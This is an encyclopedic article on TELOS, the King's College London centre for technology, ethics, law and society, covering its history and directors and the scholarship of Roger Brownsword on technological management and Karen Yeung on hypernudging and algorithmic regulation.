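# TELOS: the centre for technology, ethics, law and society at King's College London

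## The centre: its founding, people, advisory work and present state

The Centre for Technology, Ethics, Law and Society, known as TELOS, is a research centre in the Dickson Poon School of Law at King's College London. Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar who started out teaching contract law and later moved into bioethics, set it up in 2007. The law school's *Centre for Technology, Ethics, Law and Society* page lists genetics, neurotechnology, nanotechnology, robots, digital surveillance and artificial intelligence among the technologies that interest the centre, and medicine, education, public safety and climate governance among the fields where they matter. All of this work concerns how law should regulate technology and what happens when people use technology itself to regulate each other.

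Regulation of technology, the more familiar idea, means rules about how people may make, sell or use a technology. Under privacy law, for example, a customer who gives a shop an address for a delivery can usually expect the shop not to use it for something unrelated. In *The Fundamental Problem of Regulating Technology* (2008), the Australian judge Michael Kirby described how quickly such a rule can become outdated. Between 1978 and 1980 he chaired the expert group that wrote privacy guidelines for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The group assumed that organisations would collect personal information for a stated purpose and keep to it. Kirby wrote that this assumption "went out the window" when Google and Yahoo arrived.

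Regulation by technology means using a device or design to steer what people do, alongside rules or instead of them. Brownsword explained it in a lecture using the example of seat belts. Bill Jones wrote up the lecture in *Regulating Technologies* (2009) for SCL, a British society of technology lawyers. Social pressure or the threat of a fine can get a driver to buckle up, or the manufacturer can build a car that will not move until the belt is on. With such a car, nobody has to catch or punish offenders, but the driver can no longer choose whether to comply. Brownsword later built his theory of technological management around designs that remove choices in this way.

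### The launch at Easter 2007

TELOS opened with a conference at King's over the Easter weekend of April 2007. Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Stanford, gave the first address and formally launched the centre. He was a natural choice because his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* had argued that the architecture of a computer system can control behaviour as a legal rule does, often leaving users no real option to disobey.

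The records differ by a day on the date of the launch conference. Tilburg University's entry, *International and interdisciplinary conference launching the Centre for Technology and Law*, gives 7 April. A blogger's notes on a later Kirby lecture, *Kirby J on Nanotechnology and the Law* (2007), give 8 April, which was Easter Sunday that year. The conference probably ran over both days, since the Tilburg entry is for a talk on present-day technologies and the blogger was dating the paper in which Kirby summed up the conference. The Tilburg entry also omits "Ethics" from the centre's name, and King's itself has used both "Law and Society" and "Law in Society".

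According to the blogger, the programme had one session on the technologies of the day (information technology and biotechnology), another on those of tomorrow (neurotechnology, nanotechnology and AI) and a last one on technology as a regulatory tool. AI was therefore on the agenda from the start. A reporter for the technology news site The Register listed devices that speakers expected to control people: smart transport systems that steer driving, and cars that cut the engine when sensors find the driver drunk or tired. Engineers were designing these devices outside the normal procedures for making democratic rules. The Register's *Neuromancing the law* (2007) reports that a handful of speakers proposed building democratic principles into the technology itself, which some called "ambient law", but that none specified how.

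Kirby's staff at the High Court of Australia could not open a speech by the Archbishop of Canterbury, presumably because a web filter had blocked it for discussing homosexuality. They could open the Vatican's site. Kirby had the authority to get the filter overridden, but he pointed out that most people do not. There may be no right of appeal against an overcautious filter, as there usually is against a court's decision. According to the blogger, Kirby similarly said in his later lecture that the metal ticket gates of the Paris metro allow no exceptions because they cannot be jumped, unlike those on the London Underground.

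The conference was small. Kirby thought that even a meeting on the rule against perpetuities, an old and dry doctrine of property law, would probably have drawn more people. He told the participants that nobody anywhere was a real expert on regulating technologies, including himself and Lessig. He still expected TELOS to have an outsized influence because it was "one of the first organisations to tackle this issue generically", rather than one technology at a time. This was a generous prediction from a guest, but he openly based it on the idea that whoever first claims expertise in an empty field has a good chance of being believed.

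### Directors and deputies

John Philips, then dean of the law school, championed the centre, according to *School research centres celebrate milestones*, a King's College London article on the centre's tenth anniversary. Brownsword became the first director. He and Karen Yeung, another King's law professor, edited a book based on the centre's launch conference. A review of the book, *Regulating Technologies* (2010), identified the two as the core academic staff.

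Sources disagree about when Brownsword stopped being director. According to the anniversary article, he held the post until 2011. His author note for the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology*, reproduced on The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book, says he was director until he retired in 2010. An undated biography on the British government's website, *Professor Roger Brownsword*, conflicts with both, as it describes him as the current director. It also describes his chairmanship of UK Biobank's ethics council, which ended in 2015, as past, and his seat on the UK National Screening Committee, which he left in 2022, as current. The biography therefore dates from between 2015 and 2022, and Yeung was director for the first part of that period.

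Brownsword may have returned as director after Yeung gave up the post in 2018, or someone may have copied an old CV. His return has a little support because TELOS had a deputy director in 2021 and 2023, which suggests that it also had a director, and Brownsword is the only candidate supported by a source. However, King's College London's *Professor Roger Brownsword* profile, as it stood in November 2026, describes him only as the founding director in 2007.

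Yeung's term, from 2012 to 2018, is undisputed. Two undated King's College London pages, *The Centre for Technology, Ethics, and Law in Society (TELOS)* and the mailing-list page *Members of the TELOS network*, place the centre within the Transnational Law Institute, another research body in the law school. The first describes Yeung's work on big data, so the arrangement probably dates from her term. The current TELOS page mentions only the law school. In June 2017 Yeung presided over a one-day conference for the centre's tenth anniversary. The centre launched the *Oxford Handbook* there, and Helen Nissenbaum of New York University gave a keynote on values in algorithms. Yeung called the day a "coming of age" for the study of law and technology, which she thought had been narrow and fragmented until then.

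Mateja Durovic, a specialist in contract and consumer law who joined King's in 2017, was deputy director of TELOS in 2021. The legal news site Legal Cheek gave him that title in May 2021, and so did the research centre REPHRAIN in October 2023, on its page *Mateja Durovic* (2023). King's College London has since listed him as co-director of TELOS in the text of its profile *Professor Mateja Durovic* and as "Director, Centre for Digital Law" at the top of the same page. King's does not explain there whether the Centre for Digital Law is a separate body, a successor to TELOS or another name for it.

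Durovic has been a judge of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg since 16 September 2024. The court's biography, *Mateja Đurović*, gives 2024 as the year his King's professorship ended. King's still lists him as a professor but says he is not accepting new doctoral students because of his work as a judge. Despite what his profile says, he is very unlikely to be running a London research centre from day to day.

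### How the centre works

Durovic described TELOS to Legal Cheek as "an umbrella organisation for colleagues across King's", and much of its work is connecting people who hold posts elsewhere in the university or outside it. Its mailing list is open to the public as well as to King's staff. It has visiting members from the University of Palermo, the University of Granada and the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society in the Netherlands. It invites journalists to contact its members for comment.

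As of 2017, TELOS and the rest of the law school contributed to postgraduate modules on privacy and information law, e-commerce law, and reproduction and genetics. In 2021, King's academics drew on the centre's research for a two-week online course in digital law for practising lawyers and policy makers. The centre's events have included two large conferences, in 2007 and 2017, and a meeting on private law and new technologies, which King's lists under 20 April without a year.

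Because TELOS is an umbrella organisation, it is hard to tell how much the centre contributed when a member publishes a book or advises a government. It may have contributed a good deal or nothing. This is hardest to judge for the advisory reports that King's counts among the centre's achievements.

### Advice to public bodies

In the anniversary article, King's College London cited three recent reports to show that TELOS members had been "leading voices in the field", but did not say which members had worked on them or in what role.

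The connection is firmest for the report on machine learning by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The society published it in April 2017, though King's dates it to 2016 and slightly misquotes the title. Brownsword was the only law professor in the working group of fourteen, which the Oxford statistician Peter Donnelly chaired and which included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Genevra Richardson, another King's law professor, was one of four outside reviewers, who were asked to check the content and presentation but not to endorse the conclusions. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) states that members of both groups acted as individuals, so the advice came from Brownsword and his colleagues on the working group, not from TELOS.

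Many of the group's recommendations concerned the supply of data and skills. It wanted the government to release more public data in machine-readable forms, schools to teach the basic ideas of machine learning within five years, and ministers to consider paying for new master's courses. It also asked funders to support research on properties that affect public trust, such as fairness, robustness, privacy and interpretability. In the recommendation closest to TELOS's concerns, the group advised against creating governance structures for machine learning as such. It said each sector's regulator should handle questions about particular uses, although it conceded that some sectors might have no suitable regulator. For questions about data, it called for a new framework, which it left to a separate study.

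That study is also among the three reports that King's cited. The Royal Society produced it in June 2017 with the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences. Richardson co-chaired the project with the biologist Ottoline Leyser. *Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017) recommended a set of high-level principles to shape every form of data governance, and a new body to steward the system as a whole, investigate novel questions and anticipate the consequences of present decisions. The British Academy's announcement of the report, *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century* (2017), specified that this body should be independent.

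The government then planned a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The British Academy and Royal Society said in their reply to the government's consultation that the plans mirrored many of the aspirations in their report, though this does not show that the report led to the plans. Richardson's chairmanship links the report to the King's law school, but King's does not name her on its page for TELOS.

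The remaining report, *Genome Editing: An Ethical Review*, was published in 2016 by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. Its link to TELOS rests on a single mention in King's anniversary article, which names no one from the centre in connection with it. Brownsword had been a member of the Council, but only from 2004 to 2010. Jonathan Montgomery's tribute at the anniversary may be a better sign of the centre's standing in bioethics. Montgomery, a former chair of the Council, thanked Brownsword and Yeung for their leadership and said he had benefited greatly from it.

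### TELOS in 2025 and 2026

King's still has a web page for TELOS, and in November 2026 Brownsword's profile still listed it among the university's research centres. The centre's page names the two directors up to 2018 but no later ones. Neither that page nor the profiles of Brownsword and Durovic show a TELOS event, publication or appointment dated 2025 or 2026. Brownsword continued to publish in both years under his own name. No source reports that the centre has closed, merged or changed its name, so it may simply be inactive.

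King's gives no budget or staff numbers for TELOS. The only outside sponsor it mentions is the law firm Hogan Lovells, which supported the 2017 anniversary conference together with the law school.

The law school has been running events on the same subjects as TELOS through another unit, the Centre for Data Futures. On 15 June 2026 that centre hosted a conference with scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Speakers discussed AI agents and competition law, the use of copyrighted works in AI training, and the taxation of robots. TELOS, which would once have been an obvious host, does not appear in the programme, King's College London's *The UK-China Artificial Intelligence Law Dialogue 2026*.

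The Centre for Data Futures has a named director and named donors, which TELOS visibly lacks. Its director is Sylvie Delacroix, who works on ethics, habit and data. King's College London's *Professor Sylvie Delacroix appointed as inaugural Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law* (2024) records that she took up the chair, endowed by Michael Abbott and his family, in January 2024. Her centre studies how people can keep a say in the data-driven tools they use, from data collection to interface design. King's College London's *Centre for Data Futures secures prestigious Patrick J. McGovern Foundation grant funding* (2024) announced money for a "data empowerment clinic" and for research on how language models communicate uncertainty that can't be quantified. The clinic, where students gain practical experience of helping communities manage their own data, opened in October 2025. King's College London's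 *Professor Sylvie Delacroix* profile also advertises a one-day event, on 3 February, about who decides what AI agents may do on other people's behalf. King's has not presented the Centre for Data Futures as a replacement for TELOS.

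## Brownsword's theory: when technology replaces rules

Brownsword developed his theory in books and articles under his own name, most of them written after he first stepped down as director of TELOS. The theory builds on the contrast in his seat-belt example between rules, which concern what people ought to do, and designs such as the seat-belt lock, which determine what they can do.

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) uses an example from the criminologist Pat O'Malley to show how technology can gradually replace rules. A device in a car can warn a driver who is speeding, report the driver to a central registry, or slow the car by taking over the brakes or the accelerator. Drivers can still speed after a warning, or when they know the car will report them, though if reported they will probably be penalised. They can no longer speed if the device controls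 how fast the car goes.

Brownsword calls this last kind of control technological management. He defines it as using technology to manage a risk by excluding either certain actions or the people who might be involved in them, usually by designing products or places or automating processes. For example, a speed limiter stops a driver from speeding, while a driverless car removes the driver and so prevents phoning at the wheel.

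Technology that only backs up a rule does not replace it. Brownsword's book *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) gives the example of a shop alarm that sounds when someone leaves without paying, though the thief can still run. Exit doors that stay shut until the customer has paid make the theft impossible. Brownsword imagines that such a shop would also have entrance doors that keep out people with poor profiles for honesty or ability to pay, so the design could exclude people who have done nothing wrong.

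He also sorts the ways of steering people into what he calls registers. In the moral register, regulators appeal to what is right. In the prudential register, they appeal to self-interest, usually by threatening a penalty. In the register of possibility, they change what people can do instead of trying to persuade them. An amateur drone pilot might keep away from an airport because a collision could kill people, because the penalty is prison, or because the drone will not fly there. Brownsword calls the first two registers normative, since they concern what people ought to do, and the third non-normative.

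Brownsword illustrates the shift from one register to the next with an imaginary golf club called Westways. At first, members drive their golf carts considerately. When some newer members damage the greens, the club introduces a penalty, but a few people treat it as the price of driving where they like, and the old moral pressure weakens. The club then installs cameras, but these reveal members cheating at golf, which they were not installed to detect, and the man watching the screens looks away in exchange for a couple of beers. Finally, the club modifies the carts so that they stop near a green, which protects the greens however inconsiderate the members are.

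### Three answers to the Gatwick drones

Shortly before Christmas 2018, Gatwick, one of London's main airports, closed for two days after people reported a drone near the airfield. In *Law School 2061*, a 2022 review of two of Brownsword's books, the Durham legal theorist William Lucy notes that there is no footage of the drone and that some people doubt it existed. This hardly matters for Brownsword's purposes, because he is interested in how people responded. He found three ways of thinking in the response and called them Law 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. According to Döker (2025), in *Roger Brownsword (2024) The Future of Governance*, Brownsword adapted the scheme from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark.

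Law 1.0 is the traditional approach of judges and advocates, who apply settled principles to new facts. On this approach, the law already covered Gatwick. Pinto (2019), in *Drone SAFETY! The UK regulatory landscape*, lists the likely charges: recklessly or negligently endangering an aircraft, with up to five years in prison, and letting a drone endanger people or property, with up to two. Bird & Bird's *Gatwick Airport drone chaos*, a law firm note, adds an offence of using a device to disrupt an aerodrome and identifies enforcement as the real problem, because a small drone is hard to identify and its operator may be elsewhere. A Law 1.0 lawyer can therefore explain what the pilot did wrong but cannot reopen the runway.

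Law 2.0 is the thinking of legislators and regulators, who ask whether the rules serve their purpose and change them if they do not. Brownsword traces it to industrialisation. From the middle of the nineteenth century, English and American courts began to convict sellers of adulterated food without proof of intent, because requiring that proof got in the way of protecting the public. After the drone incident at Gatwick, the pilots' association complained that the exclusion zones around airfields were too small and the policing too weak. The government widened the zone to three miles and announced new police powers. In the University of Kent's *New drone rules would not have prevented Gatwick incident*, Alan McKenna of Kent Law School said a wider zone was unlikely to have made a difference. Someone who ignored the smaller zone would presumably have ignored the larger one too.

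In Law 3.0, regulators still ask what works, but they consider technical measures as well as rules. For drones, the obvious measure is geo-fencing, software that keeps a drone out of restricted areas. Britain's air traffic control company said in May 2019 that most modern, high-end drones already had it. infolaw's *Drones*, an undated guide to the law, warns that geo-fencing may be too easy to hack or circumvent.

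Because of that weakness, geo-fencing is an imperfect example of technological management. It completely stops careless hobbyists but does little to stop a determined saboteur. Brownsword seems to accept this, since he treats the Gatwick proposals as technology that supports rules and applies the idea of a new paradigm only to measures that make wrongdoing impossible. The incident illustrates how regulators think more than the regime he expects them to build.

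### Geo-fencing and the triple licence

Regulators who think in Law 3.0 terms care mostly about effectiveness, so Brownsword wants a separate test of whether a measure is legitimate. He sets it out in *Law 3.0* (Brownsword, 2020), an essay whose author note lists him as director of TELOS. Under this test, nobody should use a technology to regulate people unless it has a triple licence: a global commons licence, a community licence and a social licence.

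For the commons licence, regulators must ask whether the measure respects the conditions that any human society needs. The 2019 article lists three sets: the conditions for human existence, such as food, water and safety from attack; the conditions for agency, which let people choose their own ends and form their own identity; and the conditions for moral agency, which let people work out and act on a view of what is right. Geo-fencing passes because it protects the lives of air passengers while taking from a hobbyist very little freedom and only one small opportunity to be considerate.

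But almost any single device would pass on the same reasoning. Lucy compares agency to playing the piano, which people get better or worse at depending on how much they practise. If regulators use technology to restrict drones, then to prevent speeding, then shoplifting, people may have too few occasions to practise agency, even though no single device caused the loss. Brownsword shares the worry that technical measures could together "crowd out" the space for autonomy. To catch this combined effect, a regulator would have to license the whole environment rather than each new device.

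The community licence depends on the values that give a society its identity. Some communities may care a great deal about being governed by rules and by human officials. Brownsword suggests that a community might keep technological management away from core crimes, so that courts retain some flexibility where penalties are serious and people have room for moral development. Endangering an aircraft can bring five years in prison, so a community that followed this suggestion might have to leave drone pilots at Gatwick able to commit the offence, which few people would want. The community could answer that careless flying is more a safety problem than a core crime, but it would have to draw that line itself.

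The social licence requires a fair settlement of competing interests after open debate. Airlines and passengers want secure runways, hobbyists want somewhere to fly, and manufacturers do not want to redesign their products for every country. Brownsword requires only that a rational regulator could adopt the settlement in good faith, even if not everybody considers it best. He says the debate might lead to a human override or a requirement that the measure be reversible. For drones, an override might let the police or a rescue team fly inside the fence.

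### Why the commons come first

Brownsword ranks the three licences. A community's values cannot justify damaging the commons, and a compromise between interests cannot justify damaging the commons or violating those values. His reason is that people, whatever they want and whatever morality they hold, can argue about values and interests only if they are alive and able to form views. He therefore treats the commons as binding on every regulator, public or private, but allows communities to differ about almost everything else.

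The argument draws on his earlier work with the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld. Their *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986) built on the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's theory. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value whatever they need in order to act at all, and must claim a right to it. Because this claim rests only on being an agent, they must grant the same right to every other agent or contradict themselves.

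The 2019 argument is weaker here. Someone who cares only about their own survival can agree that they need clean water and still poison everybody else's. Gewirth tried to show that such a person is irrational. Brownsword instead speaks of agents who "reason impartially", and an egoist may decline to do so. The ranking is persuasive to people who already accept that others matter, but it is less of a proof than the word "foundational" suggests.

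Brownsword and Beyleveld also wrote a book on human dignity in 2001, from which Brownsword takes a distinction between two ideas of dignity. Some communities understand it as individual autonomy, and others as a constraint on what anyone may do with human life, so that no one may, for example, sell it or treat it as a mere instrument. Communities can reasonably differ over these two ideas. But Brownsword also has a more basic idea, that dignity lies in the capacity to freely do the right thing for the right reason, and he connects this directly to the commons.

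Brownsword worries about designs that prevent wrongdoing because they also remove the opportunity to choose to do right. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, in which laws guide the people of ancient Athens so smoothly that they hardly notice them. The Athenians almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why their actions are good or what a good life would be, and Vallor denies that they are moral beings. Similarly, a pilot who turns a drone back from Gatwick out of concern for the passengers deserves credit that a pilot whose drone turns back on its own does not, even if the passengers are equally safe. Brownsword thinks regulators should weigh the loss of this opportunity, though he does not conclude that they should leave people free to crash drones into aircraft. Regulators who look only at results will miss the loss.

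### Objections and replies

The second half of Lucy's review is a mock report from the future. Its date comes from Brownsword's *In the year 2061* (2015), which predicted that by then technological management would be a significant way of regulating people, alongside legal, moral and social norms. Brownsword saw three stages, but Lucy's imaginary historians of 2061 find one clean break, between law as a body of general principles and a "regulatory paradigm" in which the regulator is like a car mechanic, anything can count as a problem, and anything that works can count as a solution.

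As evidence that the boundary between Law 1.0 and Law 2.0 is in the wrong place, Lucy points to 1751, when select committees set about reviewing the mass of statutes on trade, highways, felonies and the poor. This was well before the industrial changes that Brownsword describes, yet people at the time complained that lawmakers pursued one goal after another and left the law incoherent. Brownsword can reply that he is describing conversations that go on side by side, and the 2020 essay does say that the newer ones join the older ones and only partly eclipse them. That is a good answer, but it makes the version numbers misleading. He has a stronger case for keeping Law 3.0 separate from Law 2.0, because a working geo-fence removes the choice that a wider exclusion zone leaves the pilot, even if the same official proposes both.

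Lucy also thinks that Brownsword underrates Law 1.0. General rules treat everyone as equal before the law, and judges can extend old doctrines to very different problems. In the 2061 report, courts develop a workable system for driverless cars from the rules on liability for animals, while legislatures are deadlocked. Brownsword (2025), in *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, in effect replies that judges usually lack both the mandate and the resources to make such policy choices. Lucy could accept this and still point out that a legislature with a mandate may do nothing. The courts in the 2061 report are fictional, so they show only that the traditional method could work.

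Another criticism is that Brownsword exaggerates how new this is. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) points out that modern states have long used detailed technical requirements, such as safety standards for buildings and vehicles, which leave people little room to decide how to comply. Ződi and Bódig also object to the word "non-normative". At the golf club, the old rule guided the players, and the new arrangement guides whoever sets up the carts. Geo-fencing similarly moves duties from pilots to the companies that write the software and the officials who set the boundaries.

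Brownsword's own account leaves room for this, since it begins with a regulator who has a view about what people should do and then builds that view into a design. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, a sequel to the 2061 article, he also asked whether the Rule of Law could apply to such designs, including the American jurist Lon Fuller's principles of legality, which require, among other things, that rules be public, clear and possible to follow. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but Ződi and Bódig's vocabulary is more useful because people who want to challenge a geo-fence need to know who set it, and the term "non-normative" draws attention away from that person.

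Ződi and Bódig are also suspicious of the contrast between principled Law 1.0 and purposive Law 2.0, because lawyers in every field use principles and purposes together. They note that Brownsword himself brings coherence back as a "new coherentism", a check that all regulation, including technical measures, is consistent with the commons and with the community's values. He can reply that this differs from asking whether a drone fits an old legal category, but bringing coherence back does show that the way of thinking he assigns to Law 1.0 remains necessary in Law 3.0.

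Döker reports one more objection. Brownsword criticises traditional lawyers for thinking inside a box, and critics say that Law 3.0 is also a box. He concedes that any way of framing the subject will be one, but says the trouble with Law 1.0 is that it has become inadequate. This is fair as far as it goes, but it means he has to defend Law 3.0 on its results. Döker's own, milder reservation is that the 2024 book, as an introduction, touches on many key concepts without examining them in depth.

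### Whether the licence can settle a dispute

The seat-belt lock is a harder case than geo-fencing. In 1974 the US Congress turned against fitting it to cars. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the device would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, but members of Congress regarded the car as a private space.

Under the triple licence, the answer depends on whether a regulator counts protecting drivers from their own carelessness among the conditions for human existence. If so, the device takes priority over the American attachment to private space. If not, Congress was entitled to put liberty first. A regulator cannot work out from the three questions which classification is right. The ranking also doesn't help if someone argues that both safety and the freedom to act responsibly belong to the commons, because the conflict is then within the top tier. Brownsword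 admits that identifying the commons will not be mechanical and that people will disagree about it.

He tests his approach on a real dispute in the 2025 article. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland's inadequate response to climate change had breached the applicants' right to private life. One judge dissented and accused the majority of inventing a new right. Brownsword thinks both sides missed the distinction between a community's fundamental values and the foundational conditions. The values, including the human rights in the community's treaties, bind because the community recognises them, while the foundational conditions, which include a habitable climate, bind even if no one does.

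He argues that the court would ideally have passed the question to an institution in charge of the foundational conditions. No adequate institution exists, so every court has a residual duty to hear such claims. On balance, he therefore prefers the majority's position to the dissenter's, although he would have given different reasons.

The theory gives a definite answer about who may raise the question and whether a court should hear it, and lawyers disagree about both. It does not determine how quickly Switzerland must cut its emissions or how much failure amounts to a breach, and Brownsword says the court "might or might not have reached the right outcome". The licence works well as a veto on measures that plainly threaten the commons and as a guide to which arguments to consider first, but close cases depend mostly on the regulator's judgement.

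### From law to governance

Brownsword now regards his 2022 book, *Rethinking Law, Regulation and Technology*, as the end of a first phase of his work, in which he largely started from law and asked what technology was doing to it. In 2024 he described the choice between law and technology as a governance dilemma. People are unhappy with law because its rules are vague, its officials are fallible and many people ignore it. Technology promises better compliance by removing the rules and the humans, but people are attached to governing themselves. Governance becomes less human the more directly a technical measure deals with the causes of their discontent with law.

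*The Future of Governance*, the 2024 book that Döker reviewed, therefore presents law as one form of governance among several. Döker explains the change through Lawrence Lessig's slogan that "code is law". Brownsword reads Lessig as putting law at the top and raising code to its level. Brownsword instead puts governance at the top, with law and code side by side beneath it.

*Five conversations* extends the list to ethics, social norms, markets and religion, all of which Brownsword calls governance projects. Lawyers can then compare a geo-fence with a criminal offence or a flying club's code of conduct and ask which governs drone pilots better, without having to argue about whether the geo-fence is really law. The philosopher Seth Lazar had read Brownsword as treating government by law as fundamental. Brownsword replies in the article that he had assumed this only for the sake of argument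 and that their positions are now very similar.

His list of basic conditions has also changed, from existence, agency and moral agency in 2019 to respect for the planet's limits, peaceful coexistence and a setting that supports human agency in 2025. Moral agency is no longer listed separately, although it was the basis of his most distinctive reason for distrusting designs that make wrongdoing impossible. He may intend agency to cover it. He still expects communities to set limits on technological management, and he predicts that they will keep renegotiating those limits without settling decisively on either rules or machines. A further book, *Generative AI and the Rule of Law*, was forthcoming when the article appeared.

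## Algorithms and AI in the work of TELOS scholars

Brownsword's theory is mostly about designs that leave people no choice. Karen Yeung, who directed TELOS after him, also studied designs that leave every option open but influence which one people choose. She wrote her main articles on the subject at King's, before moving to the University of Birmingham in 2018.

Yeung starts from a definition by Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, who describes it as an organised attempt to manage risks or behaviour for a publicly stated purpose. A regulator therefore has to set a standard, gather information about whether people meet it, and change the behaviour of those who do not. Technology can help with any of these tasks. For example, a security camera gathers information, and a car alarm responds to a break-in.

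In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) uses the term design-based regulation only where designers build the standard itself into an object or system. This includes both the seat-belt lock and the speed hump, even though a driver willing to put up with the jolt can cross the hump at any speed. Her category is therefore wider than Brownsword's technological management, which covers the lock but not the hump.

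### From the speed hump to the hypernudge

In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" for a way of arranging choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or much altering their financial incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake will sell more fruit, because people make many decisions quickly and without reflection.

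Yeung compares the speed hump, a fixed nudge, with the directions Google Maps gives a driver. A hump treats all vehicles alike, so it slows down ambulances too. It is a slightly awkward example, since a nudge is not meant to impose costs and a hump can damage a car. Google Maps calculates a route for one driver from live data about that car and the traffic around it. If the driver ignores a suggested turn, the software calculates a new route from the car's current position.

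Yeung calls this kind of continually adjusted steering a hypernudge. The system changes what it shows a person as their behaviour and surroundings change. It also sends data back to the company, which can store them and use them for other purposes, and it adjusts to trends across all its users. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas Facebook can change what millions of people see at once. According to 2015 figures she cites, the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, so Facebook's ranking largely determined which ones they saw.

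Yeung signed the article as director of TELOS and thanked Brownsword for comments on a draft. The argument is her own, and she first presented it at a conference in New York in 2015.

### Why consent is not enough

People might object to a hypernudge because of its purpose. Facebook, for example, altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in other people's posts would change what those users wrote. Even a nudge with a good purpose may be wrong if it exploits weaknesses in how people think, because it then bypasses their judgement. A hypernudge's mechanism is also hard to see because it lies inside software that companies protect as a trade secret.

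Yeung disputes the common defence that users consented by agreeing to the terms of service. She argues that hardly anyone reads them, and cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. People also deal with hundreds of companies, and small disclosures that each look harmless can add up to a serious loss of privacy. Their views about privacy shift with the setting, including the default options on a web page, so a company can nudge people into giving the consent that is supposed to justify its nudging.

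Better notices would not solve this, because companies collect data in the hope of finding uses for them later. Facebook probably had not thought of its emotion experiment when the affected users signed up, and so could not have described it to them. It could still have told them before the experiment began and let them opt out.

Yeung also distinguishes consent to the use of data from consent to deception. She imagines Facebook announcing that its algorithm encourages users to favour the political candidates Facebook favours. Someone who read this and kept using Facebook might have waived the right not to be deceived, but most people would never read it. An honest notice can also make the influence it discloses less effective, since a cafeteria with a sign explaining why the fruit was at the front would probably sell less fruit.

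Yeung's last argument applies even when consent is perfectly informed. Liberal theories usually take a person's capacity to choose as given and ask whether anyone interfered with it. Yeung argues that people's surroundings, including their devices, shape what they want and how they understand themselves. She compares users to compulsive gamblers in casinos that adjust their machines to give players what they want. Users and gamblers both cooperate willingly in something that may harm them in the long run. She therefore wants enforceable limits on hypernudging and a democratic say in how companies design these systems.

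The legal scholar Eric Goldman was more optimistic about search engines and expected competition to produce better ones if users were dissatisfied. Yeung answers that users can't easily detect what a search engine has left out, and that a handful of companies dominate the market. This is a good answer, and her case against relying on privacy notices is well supported. She has much less evidence for her claim that hypernudges are extraordinarily powerful, which rests mainly on theory and the comparison with gambling.

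Later research gives some reason for doubt. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021), an introduction to a journal's special issue, describes a study by Noemi Festic of how people use algorithmic services in everyday life. Festic found that users do not follow recommendations blindly, and that the few who were aware of the risks had ways of coping with them. But users can only resist influence they notice, so her finding does not rule out the hidden influence that worries Yeung most.

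Another criticism of the concept is that a hypernudge is an arrangement of many nudges, which changes over time in response to feedback, rather than a kind of nudge. If so, a regulator might find each recommendation harmless and miss the effect of the whole series. Yeung's own description of loops of data and adjustment fits this reading well.

The philosopher John Danaher accepted Yeung's concept of hypernudging and connected it to "algocracy", or government by algorithm. In *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, published by IEET, he wrote that Yeung was dealing with the same phenomenon he had criticised in his own work. He feared that people would live under algorithmic governance without any meaningful part in creating or controlling it.

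### The eight types of algorithmic regulation

Yeung's other main article from this period, *Algorithmic regulation: a critical interrogation* (2017), covers systems that make decisions as well as those that guide them. She took the term "algorithmic regulation" from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021) quotes the definition from a later book that she edited with Martin Lodge of the London School of Economics. The definition covers decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continually computing knowledge from data about whatever they regulate.

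Yeung classifies the systems by how they do the regulator's three jobs. The standard can be fixed or adaptive, meaning the system revises it as new data arrive. The information can be reactive (about what has already happened) or predictive. The response can be automatic or a recommendation that leaves the decision to a person. These options combine to give eight types, which the table illustrates with invented systems for controlling speed.

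| Standard | Information | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Reactive | Automatic | A camera detects a car above the posted limit and triggers a fine |
| Fixed | Reactive | Recommendation | A car warns its driver that they are above the posted limit |
| Fixed | Predictive | Automatic | A car brakes because it predicts that the driver will exceed the posted limit |
| Fixed | Predictive | Recommendation | Software tells the police where to expect drivers above the posted limit |
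| Adaptive | Reactive | Automatic | The limit changes with the traffic, and a camera triggers fines |
| Adaptive | Reactive | Recommendation | The limit changes with the traffic, and a sign tells speeding drivers to slow down |
| Adaptive | Predictive | Automatic | The limit changes with the traffic, and cars brake when they predict a breach |
| Adaptive | Predictive | Recommendation | The limit changes with the traffic, and cars advise drivers who seem likely to breach it |

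Google Maps belongs in the last group. Its standard is the best route, which changes with the traffic. It predicts where congestion will delay the car and leaves the driving to the driver. It also reacts when a driver misses a turn, so even this fairly simple case does not fit the group perfectly.

Ulbricht and Yeung discuss harder cases that other researchers found. Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede studied security systems that search airline passenger records and bank transfers for suspicious people. The software flags someone, and an officer then looks more closely. For the traveller, this is worse than a recommendation, although nobody has formally imposed a sanction. Bellanova and de Goede also pointed out that the goal of "security" is often vague and shifting, whereas Yeung's definition requires a goal specified in advance.

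Uber is also difficult to classify because the company stresses its drivers' independence, yet Florian Eyert, Florian Irgmaier and Lena Ulbricht found that drivers could hardly ever disobey the app in practice. The app measured their compliance closely, and they risked losing access to the platform. A scheme that sorts systems by their formal response could group Uber's suggestions with those of Google Maps, even though a driver who ignores Google Maps loses only time. Yeung's eight types are a useful checklist of what to find out about a system, but they do not measure how much pressure it puts on people.

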